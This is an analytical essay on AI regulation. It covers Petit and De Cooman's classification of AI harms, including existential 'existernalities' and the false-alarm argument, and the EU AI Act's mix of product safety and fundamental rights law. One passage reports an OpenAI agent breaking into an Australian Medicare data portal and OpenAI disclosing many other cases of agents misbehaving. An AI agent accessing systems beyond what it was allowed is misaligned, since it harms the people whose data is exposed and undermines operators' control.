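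Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) derive a similar policy from economic theory in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*. Their regulator first decides whether developers may release a system immediately or must test it under controlled conditions, then uses any test results to allow or withdraw it. In their model, this policy gives society the best possible outcome. A tax equal to the expected harm doesn't, because people disagree about the risks and the regulator can't see what developers expect. This supports testing over taxes where the harm is uncertain. However, a trial shows only effects that can occur on a small scale. Testing robots on a few Japanese streets may show whether they bump into pedestrians, but not how their widespread use would affect wages.

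Existernalities include a permanent state of war after the introduction of autonomous weapons, and a hostile superintelligence. The authors also list beneficial ones, including emulated minds, space exploration and time travel. They would prefer international organisations to regulate existernalities, but they expect deadlock and suggest that regional bodies such as the EU might act first. They admit that this may fail too, since the EU's expert group didn't agree on any red lines for autonomous weapons or for research on AI consciousness.

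Petit changed his mind about who should decide how to handle existernalities. In an earlier set of slides, *L'IA et sa régulation* (2017), he assigned them to "social choice" after collective deliberation and left the other two kinds of externality to experts. By 2020 he and De Cooman wanted experts and standard-setting bodies involved in existernalities too, partly because democracies are prone to knee-jerk reactions. But experts have no special authority to decide how much danger, or how much lost progress, everyone else should accept, even if they may resist panic better than a parliament.

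### Cases that fit more than one category

Other scholars have cited the model only occasionally. The University of Liège's record of the chapter version, Petit and De Cooman's *Models of Law and Regulation for AI* (2021), lists 12 citations in the Scopus database, one of them a self-citation. Petit's 2017 paper has been downloaded 7,666 times from the research site SSRN, so the model has attracted more readers than the citation count suggests. Published criticism of the model is hard to find, unlike criticism of moligopoly, and most of the objections below come from the model's own examples or from general work on AI regulation.

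Petit and De Cooman themselves provide the first difficult case, in which a self-driving car malfunctions and seriously injures a bystander. They say the accident is personal, random and rare, but not discrete, because it affects the victim's family and reveals a defect that worries the public. They say it isn't systemic either, because it isn't frequent, local or unsustainable. They conclude that a wide spectrum lies between the two categories.

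By their own definition, however, the accident should count as discrete, since one property can be enough and the accident has three. They also classify a factory robot killing a worker as discrete, although that worker may have a family too and the robot may well be defective. A better reason for treating the car differently is that thousands of other cars may run the same software. One accident is then evidence that more will follow, which makes the harm predictable and therefore systemic as well as discrete. The law can respond to both aspects, since a court can compensate the bystander while a regulator inspects the other cars.

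The same thing happens with AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by operating other software. Petit and De Cooman wrote before such agents were common, so applying their categories to them is an extrapolation. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". The breach looks discrete because it was a single event with minor effects, and that would leave it to the courts. But Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) reports that OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by mid-October. That makes the problem look frequent, and a regulator could foresee more of it. The classification therefore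 depends on whether one considers the breach alone or as part of this pattern.

The Australian government didn't learn of the breach until September. Nobody can sue over harm they don't know about, so the courts could do nothing for about three months. *Generative AI as Digital Media* (2025) lists this among scholars' reasons for preferring advance regulation to lawsuits, since people may not notice or be able to measure the harm AI does. A duty to report incidents would help, but that is itself a rule made in advance, so the courts may need some regulation even to deal with small, isolated harms.

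They also need defendants who can pay. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Uncontemplated Hazards* (2021) warns that this could become a problem if AI develops in ways its designers didn't intend. A start-up with €1 million in assets, for example, has little financial reason to distinguish between a €1 million accident and a €50 million one, because either would bankrupt it. Compulsory insurance could help, but it too requires legislation.

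The systemic category has better support. *Collective Societal Risks* (2026), by Kommerskollegium, Sweden's National Board of Trade, finds that EU law deals mainly with technical risks, illegal content and harm to identifiable individuals. Risks to society as a whole largely fall outside these categories. The general loss of privacy that Petit and De Cooman discuss is a good example, because each person may lose too little to go to court. Their model at least gives legislators a reason to consider the combined loss across society.

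### Does the risk of extinction excuse every false alarm?

For existernalities, Petit and De Cooman dismiss the objection that a ban might be too expensive. Their argument has four steps:

1. Regulators can make two kinds of mistake. They can fail to act against a real existential danger, which is a false negative, or act against one that isn't real, which is a false positive.
2. A false negative always costs humanity its existence, and a false positive doesn't necessarily do so.
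3. Nobody can correct a false negative afterwards, because humanity has disappeared.
4. Therefore the possibility of a false negative "excuses any and every" false positive.

The first three steps make a strong case for caution, but the fourth doesn't follow from them because it leaves out how likely the danger is. If a ban would certainly prevent the catastrophe, an ordinary cost-benefit calculation favors it when *p* × *L* is greater than *C*, where *p* is the probability that the danger is real, *L* is the loss if it is, and *C* is the cost of the ban. If extinction is a million times worse than the ban, the ban is worthwhile only when *p* is above one in a million. That threshold is low, but some imagined dangers are even less likely.

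One would have to treat the loss of humanity as infinitely bad to excuse every false alarm. Any probability above zero would then justify any ban. But advanced AI has some chance of destroying humanity and some chance of helping to stop a pandemic that otherwise would. If both losses are infinite, the argument supports both banning the technology and not banning it.

The pandemic example also shows that a false alarm can itself be existential. Petit and De Cooman allow for this when they write that the harm from a false alarm is not "necessarily" existential, but they don't pursue the possibility. Their own list of beneficial existernalities includes emulated minds and the settlement of space. If these would really transform humanity's future, a mistaken ban that prevented them forever would be an enormous loss. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2013 article on existential risk they cite,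 counts permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe alongside extinction.

The best reply is that a ban, unlike extinction, is reversible. This is a good reason to prefer a temporary ban while researchers learn more, provided the delay doesn't expose people to some other terminal danger. It is a much weaker reason for a permanent ban, which gives up that advantage.

It is also unclear how anyone could identify existernalities early enough to regulate them. Petit and De Cooman call them "black swans", the writer Nassim Taleb's term for extreme events that nothing in the past convincingly pointed to. But a legislator can only ban something that somebody has already thought of. The United Nations had discussed autonomous weapons at length, so by 2020 few people still dismissed them as fiction. They therefore fail the "improbable" test, although they are one of the paper's main examples.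 Because all four properties must hold, a danger stops being an existernality once experts take it seriously and estimate it well, which is when the case for acting is strongest. In a footnote, Petit and De Cooman allow for imminent terminal dangers that are no longer unpredictable, but that means dropping the rule that all four properties are necessary.

Fry (2025), in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, offers a more workable distinction, between risk and deep uncertainty. Drawing on the legal scholar Julia Black, Fry argues that some AI technologies present deep uncertainty instead of risk, because nobody can calculate how likely or how bad the outcomes are. A regulator can recognise this uncertainty without predicting a particular event. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) goes further and criticises regulators for assuming that they can identify and list AI's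 harms at all. That objection would also apply to Petit and De Cooman's systemic category, insofar as that category depends on foreseeing the harm.

The argument is also difficult to reconcile with their criticism of knee-jerk regulation. In that passage they follow Taleb in calling it a waste of time and resources to focus on black swans, and recommend "learning to learn" instead. They point out that after the Asian tsunami of 2004 people knew undersea earthquakes were dangerous, but not everyone saw what this meant for nuclear power stations until Fukushima. Yet later in the paper they recommend early legislation against events they call black swans. Such legislation isn't knee-jerk regulation by their definition, which covers only reactions to a danger that has already materialised.

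Petit and De Cooman could resolve the conflict by asking legislators to build general defences that would help against many unforeseen threats, such as the ability to shut down a dangerous system quickly. They would also have to give up the claim that every false alarm is excusable. Otherwise, a government that banned AI autopilots after a crash could say it feared something worse, and the experts they want to consult could not object that the ban cost too much.

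## The EU AI Act: product safety joined to fundamental rights

The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024. The Act treats AI systems as products, much as European law treats toys and lifts, but it also aims to protect fundamental rights such as privacy and equal treatment. Petit and Marco Almada, a legal scholar at the University of Luxembourg, argue that this combination can fail because product safety law and fundamental rights law have different structures.

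### How the two traditions work

Product safety law makes the manufacturer responsible for meeting essential requirements, which legislators set in general terms, for example that a toy for small children must not choke them. European standards bodies, which are private organisations, turn these requirements into measurable tests, such as a cylinder about the width of a toddler's throat that no loose part may fit inside. A standard that the Commission requested is called a harmonised standard, and authorities presume that a toy that meets it complies with the law. A manufacturer may use another method but must then show that the toy satisfies the requirements.

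Before selling the toy, the manufacturer carries out a conformity assessment, a documented check against the requirements. Some riskier products also need a check by an outside body. The manufacturer then attaches the CE mark, and national market surveillance authorities can inspect the toy in shops and order a recall. No toy is perfectly safe, so the law allows some residual risk, which is what remains after proper precautions.

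Fundamental rights law starts with the person affected. A court asks whether a measure interferes with a right and, if it does, whether the interference is proportionate. The measure must pursue a legitimate aim, go no further than necessary and not burden people out of proportion to its benefits. In 2011, for example, the EU's Court of Justice struck down an exemption that let insurers charge men and women different premiums. The Court held that an exemption without an end date defeated the aim of equal treatment, even though the statistics behind the premiums could be accurate.

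Kaminski and Selbst (2026) observe in *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act* that the usual test in EU law is whether someone violated a right, not whether measurable harm reached a certain level. The contrast isn't absolute, because a proportionality test also allows some interference with rights. But a manufacturer decides in advance how much risk is acceptable across all users, whereas a court decides afterwards whether a particular person had to tolerate the interference.

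Lawmakers had a constitutional reason for joining product safety to fundamental rights. The EU can legislate only where its treaties allow, and they give it no general power over fundamental rights. Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union does allow laws that improve the internal market, and Article 16 allows laws on data protection. *Considering Fundamental Rights in the European Standardisation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) suggests that these two legal bases could explain the Act's mixed approach, and calls the Act's reference to fundamental rights unprecedented in product laws of this type.

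The EU's power to legislate for the internal market also has limits. In 2000 the Court of Justice annulled a near-total ban on tobacco advertising because much of the ban did not help trade between member states. Critics who would have preferred an AI law based purely on fundamental rights therefore need to identify a treaty article that would support it.

### A hiring tool under the Act

Suppose a software company develops a tool for recruitment and a supermarket chain uses it. In the Act's terms, the software company is the provider and the chain is the deployer. The rules depend on the tool's purpose:

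| What the tool does | How the Act treats it |
|---|---|
| Infers applicants' emotions from video interviews | Banned, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons |
| Ranks applicants by their CVs | High-risk, with detailed duties for provider and deployer |
| Converts CVs into a common format | The provider may judge that it isn't high-risk, but must document why |
| Answers applicants' questions as a chatbot | Applicants must know that they are dealing with AI |

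Kaminski and Selbst compare the tiers to a traffic light, with red for bans, yellow for high-risk systems and green for everything else. They credit Petit with pointing out that a system can fall into several categories at once. A tool that ranked CVs and also chatted with applicants would be one example.

The ranking tool is a standard high-risk case, and the European Commission's *AI Act* page gives CV-sorting software as an example. The software company must set up a risk management system, keep technical documentation, build in automatic logging and design the tool so that people can oversee it. The training data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible. The company must also reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level, which Oxford Law Blogs (2025) calls "the idiom of product safety, not a bill of rights".

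The company can then certify its own tool. A provider of AI for lifts or medical devices must follow the assessment procedure in the law for that product, which may involve an outside body. Hiring tools and most other systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses need no outside check, although they're on the list largely because they can affect people's rights.

The supermarket chain has fewer duties. It must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent staff to oversee the tool, monitor how it works and report serious incidents. It must also tell workers' representatives and applicants that it is using the tool. A public hospital would also have to assess the tool's impact on fundamental rights before using it, but that duty covers only a narrow class of deployers, which excludes ordinary private employers.

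A rejected applicant can ask the chain to explain the tool's role in the decision, or complain to a market surveillance authority. The Act itself gives the applicant no right to sue the software company. To sue, the applicant has to rely on other laws, such as those on discrimination and data protection.

### Almada and Petit's three themes

In *The EU AI Act*, Almada and Petit (2025) call the law a hybrid of two classic traditions, product safety and fundamental rights. They argue that this hybrid can fail if it ignores the structural differences between the two traditions, though they don't claim that a hybrid must fail. They explain the difficulties through three themes from the study of law and technology: the pacing problem, the regulatory lens and institutional path dependence.

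Almada and Petit's presentation changed as the Act went from draft to law. They first posted the paper while the Act was still a proposal (Almada and Petit, 2022). In the October 2023 version, they called the Act a "legal medley" and proposed adjustments to its "text and spirit" (Almada and Petit, 2023). In an undated abstract, *The EU AI Act*, they add that a medley risks providing too little product safety and too little rights protection.

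The published article replaced "medley" with "hybrid" and "a mismatch between means and ends" with the regulatory lens. Almada and Petit presented the difficulties as work for those who implement the Act and write future laws, which makes sense because the Act had passed in the meantime. They also dropped "harmonized standards" and "legitimacy" from the keywords and added "ex ante risk specification" and "pacing problem". This may mean they had become less concerned with who writes the rules and more with whether anyone can specify the risks in advance, although keywords are weak evidence.

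Other scholars' work illustrates all three themes. The pacing problem affects the list of high-risk uses, which the Commission can extend without a new law. It can add a use only if that use falls within one of eight existing categories, such as employment or education, and is at least as risky as the uses already listed. Cabral argues that this is an inadequate way to revise the list. The Commission could easily add a new kind of hiring software, but it couldn't add an AI companion that made teenagers lonelier, because none of the eight categories covers it.

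ChatGPT had already exposed the problem while lawmakers were drafting the Act. They had sorted AI systems by intended purpose, which a general-purpose model doesn't have, so they wrote separate rules for such models. Fundamental rights law is better suited to novelty, since the right to equal treatment covers a new hiring method without amendment. But someone has to go to court to enforce it, and a final judgment can take years.

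A law's regulatory lens, the way it frames its subject, affects which problems regulators notice. Kaminski and Selbst object that the Act treats AI systems like lifts or toys, when many work more like a bureaucracy making decisions about people. The Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and they doubt that anyone can measure violations of rights this way.

Suppose 500 qualified men and 500 qualified women apply to the supermarket chain. The tool wrongly rejects 10 of the men and 25 of the women. Human recruiters would have wrongly rejected 30 of each. The tool is a clear improvement in the number of errors, 35 instead of 60, and women also do better than before. But it wrongly rejects women at two and a half times the rate for men, and the chain may have to justify that under discrimination law.

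The Act does require providers to examine their data for bias and, where appropriate, to tell deployers how well the tool works for particular groups. This would reveal the gap between 2% and 5%, but it would not settle whether the gap was lawful, because that also depends on whether the gap can be justified.

Institutional path dependence means that an institution's past shapes how it handles new tasks. Member states could have their existing product safety authorities enforce the Act, and Kaminski and Selbst worry that officials there know little about fundamental rights. In the national plans they cite, Finland chose its transport and communications agency as the main contact point and Italy chose its cybersecurity agency, while Luxembourg and Malta chose their data protection authorities. A country can avoid the problem by choosing an authority with experience of rights, but the same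 hiring tool may then get a different kind of scrutiny in Malta than in Italy.

### Can standards protect rights?

Kaminski and Selbst call the Act a "legal exoskeleton", with hard law on the outside and soft technical standards inside. Under the Act, for example, a hiring tool must have an "appropriate" level of accuracy. A standard might turn this into a number or repeat the vague wording, and most providers will follow it either way for certainty. Private committees would then decide much of what equal treatment means in practice, which Kaminski and Selbst call "downright bizarre". Their conclusions are close to Almada and Petit's, but they thank both men for detailed comments on their article, so the two critiques aren't fully independent.

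They also describe some public control over standards. In 2024 the Court of Justice ruled that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that the public must have access to the ones in dispute. The Commission can also reject a standard that neglects fundamental rights and write its own specifications. Kaminski and Selbst doubt that it has much incentive to do so. The Commission has twice approved arrangements for sending personal data to the United States that the Court later struck down for violating fundamental rights.

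The Court of Justice may have fewer chances to correct mistakes under the AI Act. EU data protection law gives people a right to sue both the company and the supervising authority, and national courts can then refer questions to the Court. The AI Act has no equivalent. Kaminski and Selbst's article includes a caveat from Petit that some of the Act's provisions may have direct effect, meaning that people could rely on them in national courts. A court in Sofia has already asked the Court of Justice about the right to an explanation, in a dispute over automated mobile phone bills.

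Kaminski and Selbst also regret that no harmonised product liability law backs up the Act. They overlook the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers software and which member states must adopt into national law by 9 December 2026. But the directive covers injury, property damage and loss of data, not discrimination. An applicant whom the hiring tool wrongly rejected would gain nothing from it, so their criticism still holds in such cases.

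Some scholars are more hopeful about the hybrid. *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025) accepts that extending product law to fundamental rights creates uncertainty, partly because methods for managing risks to rights are less mature than those for health and safety. It recommends "comprehensive and rapid regulatory learning". The Act allows for some of this learning through regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test systems under an authority's supervision before selling them.

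Petit and De Cooman likewise wanted legislators to test rules for systemic harms before adopting them. A sandbox could show that the hiring tool rejects more women and whether a new version narrows the gap. It would help less with deciding how large a gap applicants should have to accept, because an experiment can't discover that.

Another defence of the hybrid is that the Act doesn't have to protect rights by itself. Kaminski and Selbst acknowledge that other EU laws already give people rights and remedies, which partly justifies using product safety rules for AI. The Act could make those remedies more useful, since the logs and documentation it requires may help an applicant prove discrimination. This is probably the best case for the hybrid, but it depends on applicants being able to obtain the records and afford a lawsuit.

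### The Act in December 2026

The high-risk duties for the ranking tool don't apply yet. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through a law called the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an online guide to the amendments, the law postponed these duties by 16 months, to December 2027, for listed uses such as hiring, and by 12 months, to August 2028, for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. Existing bans stayed in place, and lawmakers added one, effective December 2026, on AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material.

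Late standards were a main reason for the delay. The Commission requested them in 2023 and wanted them by April 2025, but the standards bodies missed that date. The first draft to reach public consultation, which covered quality management, came out only in October 2025. Companies could have assessed their systems against the Act's general requirements, but without standards to follow, they would not have been presumed to comply. This is good evidence of a pacing problem, although here the standards lagged behind the law as well as the technology.

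The delay mostly affects the product safety half of the hybrid. Discrimination and data protection law still apply to the hiring tool, so a rejected applicant can sue today. But until December 2027, the applicant lacks the documentation and monitoring that the Act would require.

Critics from opposite sides agree that the Omnibus did not change the Act's basic design. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". Almada, writing without Petit, commented on the political agreement in May 2026 in *Mid-Spring Self-Promotion* (2026), an issue of his newsletter. He wrote that the reforms were never meant to address the Act's structural problems and that they arguably weaken the protection of fundamental rights in places.

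One amendment could change how the Act combines product safety with fundamental rights. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, the Commission has until August 2027 to specify where it will limit the Act's duties because another product law already gives equal or better protection. It may not lower the overall level of protection. This could spare a lift manufacturer from proving the same safety point twice, but older product laws rarely deal with discrimination or privacy, so the Commission will find it harder to judge whether they give equal protection in those areas.

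The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since August 2026. It can evaluate these models, restrict their sale and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If the hiring tool runs on such a model, the Commission can already fine the model's developer for breaking the Act, but the tool provider's high-risk duties don't begin for another year.

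Developers of general-purpose models don't have to wait for standards either, because they can use a code of practice that independent experts drafted and the Commission approved in 2025. Kaminski and Selbst warn that a weak code could become the easiest way to comply. They describe intense lobbying while the experts were writing the code, but conclude that the Commission withstood it.

### Petit on regulation and innovation

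In *The Constitution of Innovation* (2025), Petit and the economists Luis Garicano and Bengt Holmström argue more broadly that the EU has taken on too many goals and should put prosperity first. They want it to concentrate on the single market. One of their proposals is a European regime that companies could choose instead of 27 sets of national rules.

The AI Act's first article puts the uptake of AI alongside a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights, rather than ranking prosperity first. Putting prosperity first would give legislators a reason to choose lighter requirements for the hiring tool, but it couldn't remove the conflict Almada and Petit describe, because the courts would still have to apply the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which has the same legal force as the treaties.

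Defenders of EU regulation argue that it need not reduce innovation. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) compares AI with aviation and medicines, and argues that well-designed regulation is the foundation of innovation. It praises the AI Act for addressing the Collingridge dilemma by acting early while leaving room for experiments. The comparison with aviation works well where customers choose the product, because few people would board a plane they thought unsafe. It is weaker for hiring tools, because applicants don't choose the employer's software, so their distrust may not reduce the provider's sales.

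In "The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation" (2024), the legal scholar Anu Bradford instead blames Europe's technology gap mainly on its fragmented market, shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy laws and difficulty in attracting foreign talent. Petit and his co-authors also want a more unified market. They and Bradford differ more over how much digital regulation adds to the problem. There isn't yet enough evidence from the AI Act to settle that, because its high-risk duties have never applied, although some companies have already spent money preparing for them.
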